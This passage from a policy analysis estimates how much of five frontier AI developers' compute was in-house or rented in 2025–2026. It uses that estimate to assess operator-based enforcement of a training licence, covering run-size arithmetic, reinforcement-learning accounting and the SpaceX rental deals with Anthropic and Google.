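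The 57 percent covers DeepMind's research, the consumer chatbot and the AI summaries in Google's search results. Some of the evidence for it comes from Alphabet's accounts, where the company reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mostly of shared AI research. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year, including about $8 billion on compute, and used roughly 900,000 H100e for research. Google pays less for each unit of compute because it designs its own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin. DeepMind could therefore have had around 1 million H100e for research alone, which would be well over half of the internal part.

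The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the share higher still, estimating that training at DeepMind uses about 40 percent of all Google's compute, or 80 percent of the internal half. The chatbot and search summaries would have to run on the rest of that half, leaving very little for advertising, translation, maps and self-driving cars. That is hard to believe, because Google's advertising revenue is similar to Meta's and Meta seems to use about half of its AI chips to recommend posts and advertisements. Either SemiAnalysis's estimate is too high or Google's half-and-half split measures something other than computing speed.

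Epoch calls this part of its work guesswork, and its interval for the last factor runs from 32 to 67 percent. The uncertainty has a limited effect on the in-house share because DeepMind is only about a quarter of the five-company total. The in-house share for all five developers would be 48 percent if DeepMind used 40 percent of the internal half, and 54 percent if it used 81 percent.

### Meta: a similar guess, and a little rented compute

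About 74 percent of Meta's 2.31 million H100e was running. Epoch AI allocates 52 percent of the running chips, or about 0.89 million H100e, to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range of 33 to 80 percent that it calls "vibe-sy". Industry commentators estimated on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's chips. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to the AI division.

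Meta has said little that would narrow the range. In early 2025, it expected more than half of that year's capital spending to go to its core business. That business also includes spending unrelated to AI, so frontier AI could still make up more than half of the AI spending. If 70 percent of all capital spending were on AI and 51 percent were for the core business, for example, recommendation systems could account for as little as 30 percent of the AI spending. Later that year, Meta also hired aggressively for the division, and its chief executive promised the division "industry-leading levels of compute".

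Meta had also begun to rent. In 2025 it signed cloud deals with CoreWeave, Google and the smaller cloud company Nebius, and reportedly with Oracle. The deals could cost $7 billion to $8 billion a year once fully in use, but little of the capacity was available by December. In CoreWeave's results for early 2026, only two customers each provided more than a tenth of revenue, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, so Meta was paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year at that point, about a third of the contract's full rate. Epoch gives a 25 percent chance that none of Meta's rented compute was running at the end of 2025. Its average estimate of Meta's rental spending is $1.06 billion a year, which would rent about 91,000 H100e at $1.34 per H100e-hour. Subtracting that from the division's 0.996 million leaves about 0.905 million in-house.

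### SpaceXAI: counting the sites

The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval, because the company has published the number of chips at its main sites. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 newer ones, together about 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 GB200s, or 278,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 H100e (range 30,000 to 122,000) for other sites and rented compute.

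The announcement's figure of 615,000 matches the sum of these parts. Epoch's documentation gives 635,000, from a model that includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running. Using the higher figure would change the in-house share by only about 0.2 percentage points.

Some of the 61,000 was rented. xAI may still have been renting its 20,000 H100s from Oracle, but it also reportedly used smaller data centers in Portland and Georgia, some of which it may have owned. The published estimate doesn't separate rented chips from owned ones, so the calculation below counts all of SpaceXAI's compute as in-house. If all 61,000 were rented, the in-house share would fall by one percentage point, to just under half.

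### Dividing the total

The next table adds up the medians and shows how much each developer's estimate affects the result. The last two columns give the five developers' combined in-house share if one estimate moves to either end of its 90 percent interval and the other four stay at their medians. Meta's rented compute stays at 91,000 H100e throughout.

| Developer | Rented, million H100e | In-house, million H100e | In-house share with this estimate at its low end | In-house share with this estimate at its high end |
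|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 0 | 55% | 47% |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 1.583 | 46% | 57% |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0 | 54% | 47% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.091 | 0.905 | 47% | 55% |
| SpaceXAI | 0 | 0.615 | 50% | 51% |
| All five | 3.02 | 3.10 | | |

The central estimate of the in-house share is therefore 3.10 / 6.13, or 51 percent. Changing any one developer's estimate within its interval leaves the share between 46 and 57 percent.

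Several estimates could be wrong at once. The lowest in-house share comes from setting DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI at the low ends of their intervals and OpenAI and Anthropic at the high ends:

(1.008 + 0.606 + 0.551) / (1.008 + 0.606 + 0.551 + 2.185 + 1.717) ≈ 36%

The opposite settings give 70 percent. For simplicity, both calculations treat all of Meta's compute as in-house. Subtracting the 91,000 H100e it rents would lower each result by one or two points.

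The range from 36 to 70 percent is much wider than a 90 percent interval for the share would be. In Epoch's models, each developer's true figure has a 5 percent chance of falling below its interval and a 5 percent chance of falling above it. For the share to reach either end of the range, all five estimates would have to be that far off at once, each in the direction that moves the share toward that end. If the errors were independent, the chance of that would be 0.05<sup>5</sup>, or about one in three million. Because independent errors usually cancel in part, a 90 percent interval for the share would then be roughly 42 to 60 percent.

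But the errors aren't entirely independent. The DeepMind and Meta estimates both depend on how many chips Nvidia sold and how long buyers took to install them, and Epoch consulted the same research firm on how both parent companies use their chips. If the errors in the three in-house estimates always went in the same direction, the interval would widen to about 39 to 62 percent. All these intervals also depend on Epoch's judgement of its inputs, which may be overconfident.

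A longer delay in installing chips would lower the in-house share. Epoch estimates DeepMind's and Meta's compute from their parent companies' purchases, so a longer delay reduces both estimates. It estimates OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute from power capacity already in use, which the delay barely affects. With a delay of two quarters, about 55 percent of Google's chips and 62 percent of Meta's would have been running, and the in-house share would be about 46 percent.

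### Models that other companies' clouds serve

Customers can also use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the cloud companies' own services. A bank might use an OpenAI model through Microsoft, which runs the model on its own machines. Whether these chips count as the developer's compute is a matter of definition, and Epoch AI follows each company's accounts. Anthropic records all the revenue from such sales and pays for the compute, so Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic includes the chips. OpenAI didn't pay for the compute Microsoft used and recorded only 20 percent of the revenue, so the estimate for OpenAI leaves them out.

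Microsoft may have used up to about 0.44 million H100e to serve OpenAI's models, equal to about 25 percent of the compute in OpenAI's own fleet. Cloud companies reportedly received $360 million as their share of revenue from Anthropic's models in 2025. From this, Epoch estimates that sales through those companies totaled roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25 percent of Anthropic's inference revenue. Since most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training, the chips used to serve those sales were probably only about 10 percent of its total compute, or 0.12 million H100e.

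Treating the two companies alike changes the in-house share by a few points, to 47 percent if these chips are counted for both or 52 percent if they are excluded. Excluding them makes more sense for a training licence, because the cloud companies control them and the developers may be unable to switch them from serving customers to training.

DeepMind's figure also includes about 0.6 million H100e used for Gemini sales through Google's own cloud. Because these chips are in-house, Google could reassign them to training without asking another company, which OpenAI could not do with Microsoft's machines.

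### The share of the world's compute

As a share of the world's compute, the in-house part looks much smaller. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The five developers used about 38 percent of that, and the in-house part was 19 percent:

3.10 / 16 ≈ 19%

If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running. The in-house estimate would also fall, for the reason given above, to about 2.6 million, or 22 percent of the world total. The five developers together would account for about 47 percent.

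The 19 percent is lower than the 27 percent minimum for all in-house compute because it leaves out most of the chips that Google and Meta use for advertising, recommendations and other products. For a licensing rule on frontier developers, the relevant figure is the 51 percent of their own compute. The 19 percent would suit a rule meant to track AI chips in general, though it counts only these five developers.

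### Developers outside the sample

The sample leaves out Microsoft's and Amazon's own model development. Both companies train large models, but Epoch AI says it knows little about the scale of this work. It would all be in-house, since they run their own clouds. Adding 0.5 million H100e for the two of them would raise the in-house share to 54 percent.

The dataset also doesn't include any Chinese developers yet, which Epoch AI attributes to its greater familiarity with the US industry. If Chinese companies had used all of the roughly 1 million H100e they owned in-house for frontier AI, the in-house share would have risen to about 58 percent. They surely didn't, and Chinese developers also rent compute, so including them would change the share by less and could raise or lower it.

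Including smaller developers would probably lower the in-house share, because few of them can afford large clusters of their own. Adding 0.5 million H100e of rented compute, for example, would lower it to 47 percent. But many of these companies would never train a model large enough to need a licence, so leaving them out probably matters less than leaving out Microsoft and Amazon.

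## From total compute to frontier training runs

The in-house share of about 51 percent covers everything the five developers do with their chips. A training licence would apply only to runs above its threshold, which use a fairly small part of a developer's fleet and take place at a few sites. The in-house share of those runs can therefore differ a good deal from the in-house share of total compute. For example, if a developer serves customers on rented chips and trains on an equal number of chips it operates itself, all of its training runs are in-house even though only half of its compute is.

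### How developers divide their compute

Besides inference, a developer uses its chips for experiments that test ideas about data, model design and training methods, and for the final training runs that produce the models it releases. Some chips are idle at any moment because they are spares, are being repaired or have only just arrived.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes both experiments and final training runs. In 2024, R&D had the larger share, and most R&D compute went to experiments, a pattern Epoch also sees at other developers. If experiments also took most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of the company's total, equivalent to under 440,000 of its 1.74 million H100e.

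For Anthropic, the evidence is in dollars. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put its 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training, which Epoch treats as R&D compute, and about $2.7 billion for inference, a 60–40 split. Most of the $8.945 billion that the company's prospectus gives for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). R&D spending evidently grew faster than inference spending, even though revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, according to figures in EconoTimes. However, the press reports and the prospectus may define the categories differently, and a dollar of inference doesn't necessarily buy as much computing power as a dollar of training.

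Anthropic has also begun to publish some information about how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that during one week in July 2026, safety work used about 6 percent of its R&D compute and AI-driven research used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure separates experiments from final training runs.

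These splits allow a rough estimate of how much R&D compute is in-house. Half of OpenAI's fleet and 60 percent of Anthropic's come to about 1.6 million H100e of rented R&D compute. The share of compute that the other three developers use for R&D is uncertain. If it were 55 percent, 51 percent of all five developers' R&D compute would be in-house, the same as for compute in general. The in-house share would be 43 percent if the three used 40 percent of their compute for R&D, and 58 percent if they used 75 percent. Using 75 percent for R&D is plausible for Meta and SpaceXAI, which sell less AI to outside customers, but too high for Google DeepMind, because about 0.6 million of its 1.58 million H100e serve Google's cloud customers.

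A licence for the largest runs would miss most experiments, whoever operates the chips. How much that matters depends on how far experiments drive progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (R&D compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

Under this model, doubling R&D compute while labour stays the same speeds up progress by about 37 percent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the growth in R&D compute, and concludes that this strengthens the case for restricting R&D compute. The exponents are assumptions, although Tadepalli argues that the conclusion doesn't depend on that particular equation.

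In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimates the compute that went into developing each of 36 innovations used in two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. The estimates suggest that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow innovation dramatically. But among the innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, so a cap might restrict later work more than it would have restricted the methods in these two models.

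### Calculating the size of a run

Four quantities determine how many operations a training run performs:

operations = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

A chip's rated speed depends on the number format. Epoch AI uses 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, which is its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In the more precise 16-bit arithmetic, the chip is half as fast, at about 989 trillion. Utilisation, the fraction of the rated speed that a real job achieves, is well below one, mainly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

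The example in Heim and colleagues has 60,000 H100s running for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 34 percent utilisation. In 16-bit arithmetic, that gives

60,000 × (989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × 0.34 × (7.776 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>

About 38,000 chips could perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that the example is meant to illustrate over the same period, or the full 60,000 could finish in 57 days. The original numbers would be correct if utilisation were about 22 percent. With 8-bit arithmetic, the run would need only about 19,000 chips.

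A threshold in operations therefore does not correspond to a fixed number of chips. If a rule counts all operations equally, regardless of number format, a developer can also reach the threshold with half the hardware by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

Longer runs need fewer chips too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and could last a full year by around 2029, with a 90 percent interval from 2026 to 2036. Over 180 days, 19,000 H100s would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations even in 16-bit arithmetic. The developer would wait longer for its model, though, which limits how long it would want a run to last.

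### How much of a fleet one run needs

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. The table compares runs of several sizes with a fleet of a million H100e, which is slightly smaller than Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. It assumes 16-bit arithmetic, 34 percent utilisation and a 90-day run.

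| Run | Operations | H100e needed | Share of the fleet during the run | Share of the fleet's capacity over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a common regulatory threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> | 38,000 | 4% | 0.9% |
| Heim and colleagues' example | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 60,000 | 6% | 1.5% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 191,000 | 19% | 5% |
| Five times Grok 4 | 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 956,000 | 96% | 24% |

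If one run used the whole fleet, it would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three and a half days. Some experiments could be that large. A licensing requirement with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cover them too, unless the law exempted research. An exemption would give developers a reason to call a final run an experiment.

The cost is small by the standards of these companies. Running 38,000 H100s for 90 days takes about 83 million chip-hours, which would cost $110 million to $130 million at the long-term rental prices of August 2025, $1.30 to $1.60 an hour. Rental prices rose by around 30 percent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which would bring the cost to $140 million to $170 million. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing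 by 4x per year*, so such a run would have cost less than 2 percent of that. It would have been a very large commitment in 2023, when the company spent $433 million in the whole year.

The last row of the table adds one more year of fivefold growth to Grok 4's training compute. A run of that size would occupy the whole example fleet for three months, but real fleets have been growing nearly as fast as training runs. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If both trends continued, the largest runs would take up a slowly rising share of a leading developer's compute.

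This makes a developer's overall mix of compute a less reliable guide to where it trains. If OpenAI had operated 2 percent of its fleet itself at the end of 2025, it could have completed a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months without an outside operator. A run as large as Grok 4's would have needed 11 percent. Conversely, Meta rented only about 91,000 H100e for its AI division, but that was more than enough for a run at the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

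### Who hosted the largest runs

Much less is public about individual training runs than about fleets. To find models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, Epoch AI searched test results, including two leaderboards that cover Chinese models, for models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to have used that much compute. The developers of several of these models had disclosed too little to calculate the training compute directly. Test scores are an imperfect substitute because better training methods let a newer model reach the same score with less compute.

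Data on closed models, whose developers don't release them for others to run, are especially limited after early 2025. Ranking the largest runs of 2026 would be mostly guesswork, although some were surely larger than Grok 4's. The table therefore lists one leading 2025 run from each of the five developers.

| Run | Estimated operations | Probable location | Probable operator | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
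| xAI: Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Colossus 1, near Memphis | xAI | High for the operator; the operations are approximate |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unknown | Several Google clusters | Google | High for the operator |
| Meta: its largest run of 2025 | Unknown | Meta's data centers | Meta | Fairly high, since Meta had little rented capacity |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.5 | Unknown | Several rented clusters | A cloud company, probably Microsoft | High that it was rented; lower for which company |
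| Anthropic: its largest run of 2025 | Unknown | Amazon's or Google's data centers | Amazon or Google | High that it was rented; low for which company |

The operator in all five rows is inferred from what is known about each developer's suppliers and sites. For Grok 4, this inference can be checked with the formula. The chips at Colossus 1 at the end of 2025, about 276,000 H100e, could perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months. The 20,000 H100s that xAI had rented from Oracle would have taken more than two years. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, Epoch AI reports that the developers spread training over several clusters, but this doesn't change a model's classification if the same company ran all of its clusters.

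The inferences about whether the compute was rented are fairly safe, because in 2025 none of the five developers had large amounts of both rented and non-rented compute. This has since become harder to judge. Anthropic now rents Colossus 1, for example, so a new training run there could use compute operated by a company other than the model's developer, which Grok 4's did not.

Three of the five runs (60 percent) were in-house, compared with 51 percent of the developers' compute. The difference means little with so few runs, since each accounts for 20 percentage points. The in-house share falls to 50 percent if Meta's run was too small to need a licence, and rises to 67 percent if only the three models named in the table are counted.

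A count by operations is weaker still. Grok 4 is the only row with an estimate, so the in-house share of the estimated operations is 100 percent, which says nothing about the other four runs. One can instead assume that each of those used between 10<sup>26</sup> operations and as many as Grok 4. The in-house share is lowest if Google's and Meta's runs were at the bottom of that range and OpenAI's and Anthropic's at the top:

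(5 + 1 + 1) / (5 + 1 + 1 + 5 + 5) ≈ 41%

The opposite assumption gives 88 percent, and assuming five runs of equal size gives 60 percent. If OpenAI or Anthropic did an unreported run larger than Grok 4's, the share could fall below 41 percent. The figure for total compute lies within this range, so there is no good evidence that large training runs were in-house more or less often than the developers' other work.

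### Training after the main run

Even the operations in a single model's training are hard to count, because training continues after the main run. In that run, usually called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Developers then train the model further, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a grading program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely.

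These attempts are called rollouts. Producing one is technically inference, since the model generates text just as it does for a customer. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their compute use and publish a breakdown by purpose. They class rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own use of coding agents. They also distinguish customer inference that later feeds into training, for example when a developer trains a model on the answers or on paraphrases of them. A chip serving a customer may therefore also be producing training data for the next model.

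A licensing law would have to specify which of these operations count. Suppose a model used 0.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for pretraining, 0.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> for rollouts and 0.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> for adjustments based on those rollouts. With a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, the developer would need a licence only if the law counted the rollouts. Pretraining and adjustments total 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the rollouts raise that to 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The law would also need a rule for models that a developer keeps improving. If each round of training counted separately, the rounds could add up to far more than the threshold without any of them needing a licence.

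Dean and Larsen measure all compute that makes models more capable, whether it goes to pretraining, experiments, data generation or the inference that supports them, so they don't need to define a run. They still have to separate this work from other research, and they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Safety research, for example, can also improve a model's abilities, and they count such mixed work as capabilities work.

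Reinforcement learning makes it harder for an outside operator to recognise training from the pattern of activity. Rollouts don't need constant data exchange among all the chips, as pretraining does, so they look more like serving users. Unlike user traffic, they don't follow a daily rise and fall in demand, but neither do other large internal jobs, such as evaluations. The operator would also have trouble finding out whether a batch of generated text was later used for training without access to the customer's code and data.

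The main run and the later training can also take place on hardware run by different companies. A developer might pretrain a model in a rented data center, where the cloud company checks its licence, and then do months of reinforcement learning on its own chips. The cloud company would record the pretraining accurately but could not tell when the model's total compute crossed the threshold. In the invented example, it would record 0.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have no reason to ask for a licence.

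## Google, Meta and SpaceX: developers that run their own clusters

Google, Meta and SpaceX account for all of the 3.1 million H100e of in-house compute in the estimate for the end of 2025. Each trains its main models on machines that its own staff operate. All three have also rented compute from other companies, and Google and SpaceX rent out their own, including to competing developers.

### Google: an operator for itself and its rivals

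Google DeepMind trains the Gemini models on clusters that Google runs in its own data centers. Most of the chips are Google's own TPUs, but according to Epoch AI, Nvidia chips accounted for about 1.2 million of Google's H100e at the end of 2025. Google's fleet must be much larger now, given how fast Broadcom's TPU shipments grew in 2026.

Google has a strong financial reason to keep its training in-house. SemiAnalysis estimates that an hour on Google's TPUv7 costs 44 percent less than an hour on Nvidia's GB200, a chip of similar rated speed. DeepMind also avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch estimates that DeepMind's compute probably costs less than $1 per H100e-hour, well below long-term cloud prices in August 2025.

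Google's cloud division rents chips to Anthropic and has signed contracts with OpenAI and Meta. Four of the five developers in the sample, counting DeepMind, use Google's machines or have agreed to. Under operator-based enforcement, Google would check the licences of three competitors, but nobody outside Google would check Google's own.

The competitors would have reason to object. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers, which also sell AI, could put their own needs first and could "gain insight" into its compute requirements, according to Forlini. Google already knows how many chips Anthropic rents from it and for how long, because it bills Anthropic for them. It could also learn from a licence check what a run was for and when a rival planned to start. But Google has invested heavily in Anthropic and earns rent from it, so it might instead be too lenient, and a regulator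 could not safely assume either outcome.

In 2026 Google also agreed to rent compute. It will pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion in total, for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). Epoch AI presumes that the chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which would make them equal to about 280,000 H100e and the price about $4.50 per H100e-hour. That would be more than four times what Google's own TPUs probably cost it per H100e-hour. Google most likely accepted this price because it could not install enough of its own chips in time.

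Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google could cancel if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by September 30. The deal seems to have survived that date, since *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) still listed Google in October among the companies leasing SpaceX's capacity.

SpaceX's regulatory filing, as quoted in Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026), calls the contract a "Cloud Service Agreement" for "access to compute capacity", which suggests that SpaceX will run the machines. If DeepMind trains on them, it will be the first time an outside company has run machines for DeepMind's work on a large scale. In 90 days, at 34 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 280,000 H100e could perform about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than xAI used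 for Grok 4. Google may instead pass the capacity on to its cloud customers. SpaceX would then know only that its customer was Google, and Google would have to find out which of its customers were training models and what they were training.

### Meta: a large fleet of its own and a growing rental bill

Epoch AI estimates that Meta had 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, with about 1.8 million from Nvidia and just under half a million from AMD. Meta runs these chips in its own data centers. Because most of its business is social media and advertising, the clusters it has set aside for frontier models are a better guide to its training than the size of its fleet.

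In 2024, Meta announced two clusters of 24,000 H100s each. It trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, using about twice as many operations as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Late that year it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, roughly 15 percent of all its AI compute at the time. Epoch doesn't know whether Meta merged the older clusters into this one, or whether it ever used all 100,000 chips for a single run. The largest run Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released.

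At 34 percent utilisation, 32,000 H100s need about 108 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 54 days in 8-bit. Behemoth could therefore have been above or below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The full cluster of 100,000 would have reached that threshold in 34 days in 16-bit arithmetic. Meta had more than enough in-house hardware for a run large enough to need a licence, whether or not it carried one out.

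Under a deal Meta announced in October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80 percent of Hyperion, a very large Meta campus under construction in Louisiana. Meta owns the other 20 percent and leases the buildings, but any chips it installs and runs there will still be in-house compute.

Under the cloud contracts that Meta signed in 2025, by contrast, the suppliers run the machines. The table summarizes press reports and company statements about these contracts.

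| Supplier | Value | Term | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $14.2 billion | To the end of 2031 | $2.3 billion |
| Google | $10 billion | Six years | $1.7 billion |
| Oracle | $20 billion, not officially confirmed | Unknown | $3.3 billion if the term is six years |
| Nebius | $3 billion | Five years | $0.6 billion |

The total of about $7.9 billion a year would pay for roughly 670,000 H100e at $1.34 an hour, the price Epoch assumes for Meta. That is about three-quarters of the in-house compute Meta's AI division had at the end of 2025. If the division received all the rented compute and its in-house compute stayed the same, it would rent 43 percent of its compute, up from 9 percent. If its in-house compute doubled in the meantime, the rented share would be 27 percent. The second case is more realistic because Meta's fleet nearly tripled in 2025.

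The list of contracts may be incomplete. Meta disclosed that it had signed $40 billion of cloud contracts in October 2025, which overlap with the table to an unknown extent, and it signed another with CoreWeave in April 2026. But its binding commitments of all kinds, including much besides compute, were about $30 billion for 2026, falling to about $20 billion a year in 2029 and 2030. These totals are therefore an upper limit on its committed cloud spending.

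In September 2026, Epoch wrote that Meta might also begin selling some of its capacity that year. Like Google, Meta would then have to check its customers' licences but have no outside operator for its own training.

### SpaceX: two sites built at unusual speed

SpaceX gained frontier AI clusters when it acquired xAI in February 2026. Its *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus it filed in June before its stock market listing, describes the company as the owner and operator of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Colossus 1 is in an old factory building in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 2 consists of several data centers in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi.

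xAI brought the first cluster at Colossus 1 online in 122 days and the first at Colossus 2 in 91 days. SpaceX contrasts this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on undeveloped land. The comparison flatters it somewhat, because reusing a factory saves much of the construction. Even so, a developer with enough money and access to chips can evidently set up a frontier cluster, with no outside operator, in less time than a regulator would normally need to write a rule.

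The table follows the growth of the two sites, using Epoch AI's figures. The dates are those by which the chips were running.

| Date | Chips added | Total at both sites, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 of the H100's generation at Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Another 100,000 at Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| End of 2025 | 30,000 Blackwell chips at Colossus 1 and 110,000 at Colossus 2 | 554,000 |
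| April 2026 | Another 110,000 Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 | 832,000 |
| Mid-2026 | Further expansion of Colossus 2 | About 1.4 million |

SpaceX (2026) told investors in August that its computing capacity had grown from 0.4 gigawatts in mid-2025 to 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June 2026, and that it expected to pass 2 gigawatts by the end of the year. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said capacity might be closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5 at the end of 2027. Musk's forecasts are often optimistic, but the company spent $15.8 billion on AI compute in the second quarter.

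xAI moved its model training from rented to in-house compute as these sites grew. It trained Grok 2 on the chips it rented from Oracle, and most likely trained Grok 4 at Colossus 1. By June 2026, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

SpaceX also plans to put AI chips on satellites. In its June prospectus, it gave 2028 as the earliest date, but in August it told investors that it expected the first launches in 2027. The satellites would have no landlord or electricity supplier, and inspectors could not visit them. For now, these plans do not affect the coverage gap.

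### What SpaceX agreed to rent out

In May 2026, SpaceX signed contracts with Anthropic for about 325,000 Nvidia chips across the two sites. According to SpaceX, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the chips online. After the first three months, either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX presents this as an advantage because it can take the capacity back for its own models if it needs to.

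Epoch AI reports that Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has 230,000 of the 325,000 chips in the agreement, so the other 95,000 would be at Colossus 2. If those are Blackwell chips, they add about 240,000 H100e, which brings the whole agreement to roughly 520,000 H100e. That would leave SpaceX's own AI division with about 0.9 million H100e in mid-2026. Epoch's higher figure of 1.1 million subtracts only Colossus 1.

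The two companies have since enlarged the deal. Anthropic's prospectus lists agreements with SpaceX, signed between May and October, for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to Forlini. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a commentary comparing the two companies' filings, puts the combined price of two agreements at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. Either side can give notice on one agreement from January 2027, for an exit in early April at the earliest, and on the other from March, for an exit at the end of May at the earliest. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which covers the revised prospectus Anthropic filed on November 2, gives the same dates and price.

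The original contract cost about $3.30 per H100e-hour on the assumptions above, and Google's cost about $4.50. At those prices, $3.1 billion a month might buy Anthropic roughly 0.9 to 1.3 million H100e. Epoch forecasts that Colossus 2 will reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would bring the total at both sites to 2.1 million. After subtracting Anthropic's share and Google's 280,000, SpaceX would have 0.5 to 0.9 million left for itself and its smaller tenants, such as the AI start-up Reflection AI, which pays $150 million a month. These figures could be well off if prices changed in the later contracts or SpaceX delivers some of the capacity elsewhere.

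By this estimate, SpaceX would rent out most of its compute in 2027. But the lower figure of 0.5 million H100e would still be enough for a 90-day training run of 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, more than twice the size of Grok 4's.

### How a contract changed who could check Colossus 1

When Anthropic became the tenant of Colossus 1 in May 2026, about 280,000 H100e changed from in-house to rented compute. (Epoch AI's first report of the deal put the site at about 300,000.) The chips' owner and location stayed the same, so a count by either would not have changed.

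One can estimate the effect by applying the new contract to the five developers' compute at the end of 2025. Moving Colossus 1 alone gives

(3.10 − 0.28) / 6.13 ≈ 46%

instead of 51 percent. Adding the estimated 240,000 H100e at Colossus 2 lowers the in-house share further, to 42 percent. A single pair of companies, negotiating over price and supply, thus shifted the share by up to nine percentage points. That is about as much as most of the uncertainties in Epoch's estimates of individual developers.

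This assumes that SpaceX still runs the machines. SpaceX describes itself as the sites' operator and the contracts as cloud services, which supports that assumption but does not settle how much of the daily work Anthropic's engineers have taken over. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX argued to the US securities regulator in June that it did not need to file the agreements because either side could leave with 90 days' notice. Without them, public documents would provide only a summary of the agreements, even for a question as basic as who could stop a training run at Colossus 1.

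The change is also easy to reverse. If SpaceX gave notice in January 2027, it could be training its own models on part of the capacity by April. The 90-day notice period is about as long as the training run in Heim and colleagues' example, so a cluster could lose its outside operator in the time it takes to train one model. Some of SpaceX's other contracts are shorter. In August, SpaceX reported $6.7 billion of new cloud revenue that it would earn over six months. A regulator that surveyed the industry once a year could easily work from an outdated list.

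SpaceX's accounts show that little of this rental income is certain. At full price, the original Anthropic contract and the Google contract would bring in about $74 billion by mid-2029. Yet the cloud agreements that SpaceX signed in the second quarter included only $14.1 billion in contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE. The rest probably depends on the customers not cancelling.

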